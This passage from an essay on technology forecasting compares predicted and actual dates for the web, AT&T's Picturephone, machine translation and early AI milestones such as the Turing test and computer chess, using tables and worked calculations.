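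Stevens (2023), in *Code and critique*, reports that Nelson has long regarded the web as a deeply problematic version of his ideas. Nelson objects that its links break and run only one way, that readers can't trace a quotation to its origin, and that it has no system for managing versions or rights. On his terms the web is a partial match that lacks the four guarantees. Other people have since supplied rough substitutes for some of them. Search engines gather links that point to a page, archives save old copies, and many publishers charge for access. These substitutes count against Walker's claim that "no system less ambitious" could be as useful or important, although none covers the whole web as Xanadu was meant to cover its library.

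Bush was right that people would one day have linked personal libraries, but he was wrong to rely on microfilm, which could not do the job even in his own laboratory. Nelson correctly chose digital computers, screens and networks, but he was wrong about the rules for joining them.

The web became public 46 years after Bush's essay and 26 years after Nelson's paper, but neither work gave a date for it. The firm dates came from people who had a company, a budget and a prototype, and those dates were badly wrong. Berners-Lee was more cautious, writing in his proposal that in ten years "there may be many commercial solutions" to CERN's problem. There were by 1999, but the word "may" meant that his forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

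## Why did video calling spread decades after the Picturephone?

The Picturephone was a video telephone that the American telephone company AT&T sold to businesses in Pittsburgh and Chicago in the early 1970s. Unlike the Analytical Engine and Xanadu, it worked and reached paying customers on time. In 1969 its engineers expected service to start in mid-1970, and it started on 30 June 1970. But AT&T's forecasts of demand were at least a hundred times too high. Video calls became common only after most people already owned a computer or phone that could make them.

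### From demonstration to service

The idea of video calling is nearly as old as the telephone. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* traces it to an 1878 cartoon in the British magazine *Punch*. On 9 April 1930 Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, showed reporters a two-way system linking two buildings in New York. Baird (1971), in *The Picturephone System*, wrote that this demonstration came long before the technology that could make video calling practical, most of which engineers developed in the 1960s. He thought it reasonable to expect that video calls would "eventually" become a normal way to talk, but gave no date.

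AT&T exhibited the Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. Visitors stood in long lines to talk to people at Disneyland, according to Sound & Vision's *Flashback to 1964*. That year AT&T also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* reports that only about 70 people used them in the first six months. The booths were gone by 1968.

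The 1970 Picturephone sat on a desk and showed a black-and-white picture of about 250 lines on a screen roughly five inches across. It needed two pairs of telephone wires in addition to the usual one, with equipment about every mile to correct the signal. Beyond six miles, other equipment was to turn the call into a digital stream of 6.3 million bits per second. On one type of long-distance cable, each stream took the space of 300 ordinary telephone calls.

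That made the service expensive, at $160 a month according to The Verge Today. The mayor of Pittsburgh made the first call, to the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who was a block away.

### The demand forecasts

AT&T officials predicted that the Picturephone would have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology. Digital Trends reports a lower forecast of 50,000 sets in 25 cities for 1975, but the same forecast for 1980. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. The service peaked at about 500 subscribers, most of them in Chicago, and AT&T gave up marketing it nationwide in 1973. By July 1974, Pittsburgh had five sets left, according to BizTech Magazine (2017). AT&T spent half a billion dollars on research and development between 1966 and 1973, or about a million dollars for each subscriber at the peak.

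Julius Molnar, the executive vice president of Bell Labs, had made a bolder forecast in the company's *The Picture of the Future* (1969). The telephone had largely displaced letters and telegrams, and he predicted that "before the turn of the century Picturephone will similarly displace today's means of communication". He also expected it to reduce shopping trips, city traffic and the need for dense cities.

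Molnar's evidence came partly from his own colleagues, who used Picturephones between Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters and agreed that the picture added important information. Telephone company staff were a poor sample of the public. Bell Labs was also running a trial with 41 sets at the Westinghouse Electric Corporation and described the users there as enthusiastic. But those users could call between Pittsburgh and New York, so they were testing a more useful service than the one that went on sale in 1970, which had no long-distance calls. Bell Labs had named executives with offices in different places as the natural first customers, and the new service could not connect them.

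### Whom could a subscriber call?

A video call needs a set at both ends. Suppose a city has 500,000 telephones and N Picturephones, and every telephone is equally likely to have one beside it. The chance that a subscriber can make a video call to a given contact is

p = (N − 1) ÷ 499,999

If each of a subscriber's 50 regular contacts has a Picturephone set with probability p, the chance that at least one has a set is about 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

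| Sets in the city | Chance that a given contact has one | Average number among 50 contacts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.006% | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50,000 | 10% | 5 | 99% |

At its peak, AT&T had roughly 500 Picturephones in the whole country, so a real subscriber's chances were worse than the second row suggests. Even if AT&T had reached the million sets it forecast for 1980, the country had 100 million telephones, so a customer could have made video calls to only one contact in a hundred.

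People's contacts are not a random sample, however. A company that buys 41 sets gives each user 40 colleagues to call, so it made sense to start with businesses. According to Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* (2010), the Swedish manufacturer L. M. Ericsson planned to start with separate corporate campuses and link them later. Ericsson's videophone could also show documents clearly, which AT&T's could not. It did fairly well in trials, but the company decided it was not worth launching.

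Trials in closed groups, where everyone who matters can have a set, help show whether a shortage of people to call was the only problem. At a Chicago hospital system, staff used the Picturephone mainly as a hotline, and it was gone the day government funding ended, which suggests that having people to call was not enough. In Phoenix, Arizona, by contrast, the city wanted to keep a trial system at its own expense. The system linked the courts, probation officers, the jail and the public defender's office, and lawyers used it heavily to talk to prisoners, though they made no fewer visits in person. By then, however, AT&T had decided that the business was not viable.

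### How much was the picture worth?

A. Michael Noll, an engineer who had worked on market research at AT&T, argued in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that the Picturephone failed because the picture added little to an ordinary telephone call for most customers, and that technology and cost had little to do with it. He thought the picture's value may have been negative for some people.

Some people might have preferred not to be seen. Molnar had noticed that newcomers worried about how they would look on screen, but he expected this to pass once the novelty wore off. Hannah Spaulding, a communications scholar whose work Bunk's *A Prehistory of Zoom* summarises, blames privacy fears and the pressure on women over how they and their homes looked. Users could turn the camera off, but some worried that the other person would wonder why.

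Cheaper videophones also failed, which supports Noll on cost. In 1992 AT&T introduced the VideoPhone 2500, which sent colour pictures over an ordinary telephone line and cost $1,500. A pair cost $3,000, less than a year's rent on two Picturephones even before allowing for inflation. Sales were again disappointing, but price was not the only thing that had changed. AT&T had also made the picture worse, and the first buyers had almost nobody to call. The new machine showed at most ten frames a second, against 30 on the Picturephone, and NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500* quotes Noll's complaint at the time that the image was smaller and less clear.

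Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, replied that Noll had overstated the failure. They pointed to field trials in which people kept using videophones, and to falling costs and better standards. They expected people at home to use video mostly for routine social calls, which is close to what happened. Carey and Elton later found that calls between grandmothers and distant young grandchildren were relatively popular.

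Noll was probably right that the picture was worth little, even though video calls later became popular. Its low value made the price more important. Suppose seeing the other person adds five cents to the value of a call, and someone makes 200 calls a month. The picture is worth $10 a month if every contact has a set, and ten cents if one contact in a hundred does. Hardly anyone would pay $160 for that, but many people would accept it free with something they already owned.

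In *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), the historian Kenneth Lipartito examined the social meaning of calling a technology a failure and questioned whether the word was right for the Picturephone. NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure* quotes his observation that after a bold project fails, "others continue along the same road". AT&T's plans give this some support, because its engineers designed the network to carry computer data as well as faces, which were later among the internet's uses. But later video calls ran on a different network, and Carey and Elton thought the name was probably the only useful thing AT&T salvaged from the Picturephone. Lipartito's argument is a good reason not to dismiss the idea of video calling because one product failed, but it does not make the forecasts that gave numbers and years any more accurate.

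*On the persistence of lackluster demand* (Wymbs and Schnaars, 2004) is mainly about repeated overestimates of demand. Wymbs and Schnaars concluded from the videophone, among other lessons, that press enthusiasm does not make a product succeed and that growth often takes longer, and reaches a lower level, than people expect. Carey and Elton likewise wrote that every forecast they knew of had greatly overestimated the use of videophones. Overestimating was easier because people forgot earlier attempts. In 1989, 25 years after AT&T opened its booths, the *New York Times* described a new model as the first videophone the public could use. These histories are better at explaining why companies kept trying than why customers kept refusing.

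### The equipment people already had

Engineers knew early on how to make video calls cheaper. Most of a picture stays the same from one frame to the next, so a machine can save capacity by sending only the changes. Bell Labs had demonstrated this by 1969, but the equipment was too complicated to be cheap. In the early 1990s an international body agreed on standards for *codecs*, devices that compress and restore the signal. These standards allowed calls at as little as 64,000 bits per second, about a hundredth of the Picturephone's rate, with a fairly acceptable picture if people kept still.

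The standards also let different manufacturers' machines call each other. They helped sell equipment for company meeting rooms, where the cost of a system had fallen from nearly a million dollars per site in the early 1980s to under $10,000 by the mid-1990s. They did little for videophones, because cheaper transmission was not enough while people still had to buy a special machine. *Distance Multimedia* (2008) admits that its author's book of a dozen years earlier was wrong to expect videoconferencing to become mainstream by the end of the 1990s.

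Broadband internet removed most of the remaining cost. By the mid-2000s anyone with a fast connection and a computer could add a webcam for $50 to $100, and many computers already had one built in. Skype, an internet calling program launched in 2003, offered video by early 2006. Both people had to use Skype, but the program and calls between its users were free. Carey and Elton judged the picture and sound on such systems much worse than the original Picturephone's, so poor quality can't be the main reason the earlier service failed.

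Free calls did not immediately make video popular. In 2010 Carey and Elton still described the uses of videophones as "the tiniest of markets" and would not predict success for any of the new ones they considered. But they saw that a phone bought for other reasons could let its owner try video at no extra cost. Apple introduced FaceTime, its video calling service for the iPhone, that year. If 80% of a person's 50 contacts own a suitable device, that person can video call 40 of them, even if none of them ever decided to buy a videophone. Using devices people already owned solved a problem that AT&T had failed to solve, because AT&T had to persuade people to pay for a network before anyone was on it.

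The coronavirus pandemic, which nobody forecasting demand in 1970 could have foreseen, brought mass use of Zoom, a video meeting service, in the spring of 2020. Earlier disruptions to travel, including the attacks of September 2001 and the SARS outbreak, had increased videoconferencing only briefly. In 2020 the disruption lasted longer, and many people already had the equipment. For office workers and families who could not meet in person, the alternative to a video call was now a telephone call or nothing. Some of the growth would probably have come anyway, since Skype and FaceTime were already familiar, but it is hard to say how much.

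AT&T's forecast of a million sets by 1980 failed, because it had stopped selling them by then. If Skype's free video calls in 2006 count as fulfilling the forecast, the wait from 1970 was 36 years instead of 10, a ratio of 3.6. Molnar allowed 31 years, from 1969 to the end of the century. Mass use came in 2020, after 51 years, a ratio of 1.6. Even that only partly matches Molnar's prediction, because video calls have not displaced ordinary phone calls or written messages. After the poor start in Pittsburgh, AT&T conceded that video calling would probably not be widely used in homes until the 1990s, which was also too early.

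## Why did machine translation take decades instead of five years?

Unlike the Picturephone, which worked but found few buyers, machine translation had eager sponsors long before it worked well, because American government agencies wanted to read Soviet science. In January 1954, the leader of a public demonstration forecast that computers might be translating several languages within five years. A research centre got a system that gave the rough sense of a Russian paper after nine years, and the public got free translation on the web after 43. People still dispute whether machines have matched professional translators.

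### Weaver's code-breaking analogy

Warren Weaver, a mathematician in charge of science grants at the Rockefeller Foundation, made the best-known early argument for machine translation. In *Translation* (1949), a memorandum he sent to about 200 acquaintances, he proposed treating a Russian article as an English one "coded in some strange symbols". He had heard a wartime story about a mathematician who enciphered a Turkish message of about 100 words. A colleague deciphered it by the next day without knowing Turkish or what language the message was in. Weaver inferred that all languages share statistical regularities that a computer could use.

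The colleague had recovered the Turkish words but still did not know what they meant, because breaking the cipher was a separate task from translating the message. Hutchins (1999), a historian of the field, records that researchers soon recognised a fallacy in Weaver's analogy.

Weaver's suggestion to use context lasted better. "Fast" can mean "rapid" or "motionless", and a reader can tell which only by seeing enough of the words on either side. Weaver knew that a computer could not store every phrase. A vocabulary of 2,000 words gives 4 million possible pairs, but 3.2 × 10¹⁶ possible phrases of five words.

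Warren Weaver made only a modest claim for machine translation. He thought "perfect" translation "almost surely unattainable", but translation with a stated percentage of error "almost surely attainable", and he would have accepted inelegant but intelligible versions of scientific papers. He gave no date, so his timing can't be scored. When he tried to interest the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the idea in 1947, Wiener replied that mechanizing language seemed "very premature".

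### The demonstration of January 1954

Léon Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the languages institute at Georgetown University. He wanted to show through a practical test that machine translation was feasible, and IBM agreed to collaborate. On 7 January 1954 in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English.

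Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes the program in detail. Its dictionary had 250 entries, made up of word stems and endings, and gave each at most two English equivalents. Number codes on the entries triggered one of six rules. These could choose between the two equivalents, omit a word or reverse two neighbouring words. For the Russian *ugla*, "of angle", the program worked as follows:

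1. It found the stem *ugl-*, with the equivalents "coal" and "angle".
2. A code on the stem told it to check the next entry, the ending *-a*, where another code selected "angle".
3. The ending had its own equivalent, "of", and a rule put this before the noun.

The team chose the sentences to suit the rules. Most of the sixty or so were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". About twenty covered politics, law and other subjects, and the team wrote dictionary entries for them. Reporters preferred these sentences to the ones about chemistry. None of the sentences was negative, compound or a question, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The dictionary stored forms such as "is determined" whole, so the program never had to analyze verb forms.

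The *Christian Science Monitor* reported Dostert's forecast that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "may well be an accomplished fact" in important areas of several languages. Dostert also guessed that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules (Chemical & Engineering News, 1954). Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a purpose-built translating machine in three to five years, according to a press report that Hutchins (1994) reproduces.

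The demonstration was a poor basis for that guess. It showed that a computer could apply translation rules, but the rules used only adjacent entries and covered sentences the team already had. Adding a word to the dictionary was easy as long as it fitted an existing pattern. An ordinary scientific paper has many other patterns, and its words have more than two possible meanings.

Lack of money explains part of the delay, but not most of it. Georgetown got no official support for further research until June 1956. The group then studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Counted from the 1956 grant, the five years would have ended in 1961, but when the project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people still had to correct them.

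### "The box was in the pen"

In 1952, the Israeli philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of the decade, he thought the field's goal, which he called fully automatic high quality translation, was impossible. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he made up a short passage in which a boy, Little John, searches for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

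"Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose the second meaning. A human reader chooses it because he or she knows that a toy box is too big for a writing pen but fits in a playpen. The passage doesn't give those sizes, so Weaver's N words would help only a reader who already knew the sizes.

Colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know more facts than anyone could list. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might one day make such inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

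Bar-Hillel first gave the example in a 1959 report, and researchers in Cambridge replied the same year. Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read the sentence about the box to eight people without the rest of the passage, and it puzzled them. When they heard the whole paragraph, all eight took "pen" to mean playpen, though they said it could also mean a pigpen if John lived on a farm. The test is small, but it suggests that people need the context too. It doesn't answer Bar-Hillel's argument, because the eight people knew how big toy boxes are. Masterman (1959) argued for the lesser goal of "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation, which Bar-Hillel's example does not rule out.

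Later systems have refuted the strongest part of Bar-Hillel's claim. A current large language model, a program trained to predict words in a vast amount of text, will normally translate "pen" in this passage as a playpen. It learned enough about boxes, children and pens during training to make the right choice, without being given an encyclopedia in the form he imagined.

He was right that no program of his time could get past the obstacle. In a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that machines would never consistently produce high-quality translations unless they could learn, which agrees with what happened. He was right about the near future but wrong about what was eventually possible, the reverse of Dostert's error.

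Bar-Hillel also explained why rapid early progress had misled people. His example was a twenty-word Russian sentence with a few tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three meanings each, 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. Researchers who counted renderings thought they had nearly finished, because over 99% of the possibilities were gone. But a fifth of the words were still unresolved, and they were the hardest ones.

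### What the ALPAC committee found

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for the three US agencies that funded machine translation research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 with John Pierce of Bell Labs as chairman. The committee defined machine translation as useful output without human editing. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine in that sense, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it.

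The committee printed passages from four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". In a separate test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than those reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing reduced these gaps but made the work expensive. The US Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside human translators.

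There was also little shortage of human translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee therefore advised the government to fund scientific research on language, along with practical aids such as computer-made glossaries. It did not expect the research to improve translation soon.

Hutchins says in *ALPAC* (1996) that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. People became embarrassed to admit an interest in machine translation, one example of the wider loss of confidence in AI. But Georgetown had already lost its funding in 1963, before the committee existed, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. The committee put ten years of spending at $20 million, but this included computer equipment and other work. Hutchins puts American spending on machine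 translation itself nearer $12–13 million.

Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but faults the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies. He also thinks it was unfair to compare the output of general systems with the 1954 translations, which read better because the team had built the program around those sentences.

Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the committee the best forecast in the report. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would someday be feasible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess how soon" researchers would have the knowledge it required.

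### Translation from statistics

In the late 1980s a team at IBM stopped writing grammar rules and calculated which translation was most probable. Peter Brown and colleagues described the method in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French.

The method assumes that a foreign text f began as an English text e and got garbled on the way, as if it had passed through a noisy telephone line. The computer looks for the English text that most probably produced it:

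ê = the e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English, which the computer estimates from how often short sequences of words occur. P(f | e) is the probability that e would become f in the foreign language. To calculate it, the computer starts with rough estimates of which words correspond in paired sentences, counts the matches, uses the counts to improve the estimates, and repeats. The formula is Bayes' theorem without the division by P(f), which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the choice.

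Take the Russian phrase that the Air Force system got wrong. The Russian word for "cell" also means "cage", and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric". Suppose the two probabilities are as follows:

| Candidate | P(e) | P(f \| e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cells of different tissues | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| cages of different fabrics | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

The second candidate matches the Russian words slightly better, but people write the first far more often. The first candidate's product is about 270 times as large, so the computer chooses it without any rule about biology.

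The formula revived Weaver's idea of a foreign text as English in disguise, and History of Information's *The Origin of Statistical Machine Translation* notes that his memorandum is reputed to be the method's origin. But Bar-Hillel had warned researchers against overestimating statistics. Nobody could have used the method on this scale in 1954, because it needed millions of words of translated text in digital form, and the magnetic drums that held the 701's dictionary had room for only about 41,000 characters. More funding in the 1970s might have produced better rules, but it would probably not have supplied the text and computing power much sooner.

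### Neural networks and the transformer

Statistical systems joined short phrases and often missed how distant words were related. In 2014 research groups began translating with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights. One network turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, called vectors, and a second used them to produce the translation one word at a time. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added *attention*, which let the second network rely more on the source words most relevant to the next word. Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016.

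Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier networks usually read a sentence in order, but a transformer compares all its words at once. In each layer, it replaces the vector for word i with a weighted sum:

new vector for word i = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢₙvₙ

Each v is a vector calculated from one word in the text, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. The network calculates the weights from how well the words' vectors match. In Bar-Hillel's passage, the vector for "pen" can take in information from "toy" and "box" even though the words are in different sentences. This is a form of Weaver's context of N words, with a large N and weights that the network learns from examples. The network can make the comparisons in parallel, which made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

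### Has a machine matched a professional translator?

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system matched human translators. Bilingual judges had scored translations of news sentences without knowing which came from the machine. The machine's scores were not statistically significantly different from those of professional translators.

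Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations, both as single sentences and as whole documents. When they judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human in 52% and the machine in 37%. A sentence can read well alone but use a different name for someone mentioned two sentences earlier. Antonio Toral and colleagues (2018) also found that part of the Chinese test material had itself been translated from English, which made it easier to translate back. The Microsoft result therefore supports parity on separate news sentences translated from Chinese to English, but not on the documents that translators are paid to produce.

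The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year. Large language models had become strong competitors by 2024. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) gave that year's report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, a subtitle declaring that the age of these models had begun but that machine translation remained unsolved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers 30 language pairs and deliberately harder texts. Professional annotators judged translations for about half of the pairs, and general-purpose language models were among the best systems.

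A translation system's rank can depend on whether people or automatic metrics judge it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic scores and warned that these might favour systems that generate several translations and use similar scores to choose one. The organisers planned to replace that ranking with one based on human judgements.

The 2026 WMT round covers 23 translation directions. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which a language model repeatedly revises its translation and other models vote between pairs of versions. On the 2025 material, this voting chose clearly better translations than scoring each version separately. Both methods are automatic, so the result is little evidence of how either compares with a human translator. For the final ranking,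 WMT (2026) planned to have people compare the systems' translations directly, leaving out only obviously bad entries.

Even a good human ranking of the 2026 systems would not show whether they match professional translators. According to WMT's instructions, the reference translations for that round, where there are any, are machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected and checked. A system could match such a reference without matching a professional who translated from the original.

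### How long was the wait?

Dostert's outer limit was five years from January 1954. The size of his error depends on what counts as translation.

| Meaning | First clear case | Actual wait | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable gist | Georgetown's system at Euratom in Italy, 1963 | 9 years | 1.8 |
| Everyday use | Free translation on the web, 1997 | 43 years | 8.6 |
| Professional quality | Not established across languages and subjects by 2026 | Over 72 years | Over 14 |

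Dostert's "meaning conversion" in "important functional areas" sounds most like the first row. The Euratom system only partly matches his prediction, because he expected several languages and the system translated only Russian into English. Its readers also had to tolerate errors like the "maritime piglets."

The date in the second row is when the search engine AltaVista opened its free Babel Fish service. Babel Fish ran on rule-based software from Systran, whose founder had worked on the Georgetown project, so everyday use began before statistical translation reached the public. Use later became much wider, and in 2016, 62 years after the demonstration, Google reported more than 500 million users of its own service.

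If we count Microsoft's 2018 claim as professional quality, the third wait falls to 64 years, 12.8 times the five years Dostert forecast, but only for Chinese news sentences judged one at a time. Dostert missed his date under all three meanings. The usual summary of his forecast leaves out the words "may well" and so makes it sound more confident than it was.

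## What dates did the founders of AI give, and how did they fare?

Dostert's forecast was only about translation. In the 1950s and 1960s, a few mathematicians and computer scientists also predicted machines that could pass for a person in conversation, beat any chess player or do any intellectual work. Their best-known dates fell between 1967 and 2004, and each passed before anyone had built the machine predicted. Some of these forecasts are less sweeping in context than in the lists that circulate today, and one famous quotation may be invented.

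### Turing's fifty years and his hundred

In the *imitation game*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) proposed it to replace the question of whether machines can think. He believed that "in about fifty years' time", or around 2000, people could program a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the person after five minutes.

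Turing had a general argument that a computer could do this. A digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. His support for the date was much thinner. He guessed that the program would need no more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and noted that he himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day:

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

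Turing took the fifty years as given and calculated the number of workers needed. With 600 workers, the same calculation would have given five years. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he hoped for a faster method, such as programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 284 students and online workers. Each interrogator had up to five minutes to talk to a person and a program side by side. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to act like an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, persuaded interrogators that it was the human in 73% of its games. Without that persona it persuaded them in 36% of games, still above the 30% Turing had predicted, but in only 28% when the interrogators were students.

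Turing's threshold is quite low. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and it fooled 27% of the online workers. Some interrogators judged it human because it was too rude or sarcastic to match their idea of an AI. People in 1966 had no such idea, so ELIZA might not have done as well when it was new.

Turing's date was wrong, since no program had met his criterion by 2000. The organisers of a 2014 contest claimed success for a program posing as a Ukrainian boy, but even that would have been 14 years late. If the 2025 result counts as the first clear success, it took 75 years instead of the predicted 50, or 1.5 times as long. Turing also underestimated the storage. Llama 3.1, which fooled 56% of interrogators with the same persona as the program that succeeded in 2025, has 405 billion numerical weights. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500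 times his figure, so his prediction matches only partly on storage.

Researchers still argue about what the game measures. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games and made small talk in 61%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass. This matters for deciding whether the winning program thinks, but not for judging Turing's date, because he predicted only how often interrogators would be right.

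Turing gave a longer estimate in a discussion that the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* When the mathematician Max Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", Turing replied that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand any chance. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, therefore calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass around 2000. She is right about the unrestricted test, but Turing did forecast in 1950 that a machine would achieve a weaker performance by then.

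The 1952 forecast may have been too pessimistic. Interrogators in the 2025 study could ask anything they liked, so on a generous reading a machine succeeded after 73 years. A stricter reader would want hours of questioning by experts, which the study did not attempt, so the verdict is "undecided". The verdict is the same for Turing's belief that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People did say casually that a slow computer was thinking, but anyone who said seriously in 2000 that a machine was thinking could expect others to disagree.

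### Simon's chess champion

Herbert Simon made his ten-year chess forecast in a 1957 talk. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, also quotes Simon's prediction that within the same ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". The website Boys Who Cried AI reproduces a fuller version of the chess forecast, which includes the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition".

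In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It won a match rather than the title, but Simon had made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing. The wait was 40 years, four times the predicted 10. The music forecast is harder to score because the answer depends on which critics one asks.

Simon had some reason to treat chess as more than a game. He and his colleague Allen Newell had already helped write a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Like playing chess, proving a theorem involves starting from a given point and choosing among permitted steps to reach a goal. The difficulty is the number of possibilities. If every chess position offers 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means examining about 656 billion.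 A program therefore needs rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to try. Many other problems can be described as searches of this kind.

Early researchers concluded that good chess relied on the same principles as all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. In a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck thought somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. The blog post *Chess as THE prototypical problem for AI* (2022) similarly objects that chess is very specialised and not characteristic of human thought.

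Most everyday tasks also lack the defined moves and exact test of success that make chess and logic suitable for a search. Nobody can list the legal moves in a conversation or test exactly whether a machine has understood a story. Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the world chess champion without being able to do anything else. Turing had been more cautious in 1950. He suggested two possible starting points, chess and teaching a machine to understand English, and recommended trying both.

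### Machines that could do any intellectual work

In 1960, Simon wrote his most quoted sentence, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The web list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* dates it to 1965 and quotes it without context. Muehlhauser points out that Simon immediately went on to list jobs in which people would keep their greatest *comparative advantage*, including operating earth-moving equipment, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI.

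The list changes less than it seems to, because comparative advantage depends on relative performance. Suppose a machine does sums a thousand times as fast as a person and repairs roads twice as fast. People should still repair the roads, because they lag the machine least there. So Simon could consistently believe both that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980 and that people would still have jobs. In context, his forecast about employment is milder, but his claim about what machines could do was still wrong.

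Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 then and lived until 2016, but the word "may" makes the sentence almost impossible to refute. He was firmer in 1967, when he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on codes, revised his dates several times:

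- In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years. This was conditional on its happening within a century, which he thought more likely than not.
- In 1962 he expected a machine with the intelligence of a baby, which people could educate and then ask to design a better machine. He named 1978 and a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion.
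- In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He defined it as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
- In 1970 he put the same machine at about 1994, give or take ten years.

In the 11 years between the first and last of these forecasts, Good pushed his central date back 15 years, from 1979 to 1994. He was at least adjusting his dates, although he was not describing the same machine each time.

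The table uses the latest year each forecast allowed and counts Minsky's "generation" as 30 years. The ratios assume that the machine has still not arrived in 2026, so they are minimums.

| Forecast | Latest year | Predicted wait | Wait so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | 1989 | 30 years | 67 years | 2.2 |
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | 20 years | 66 years | 3.3 |
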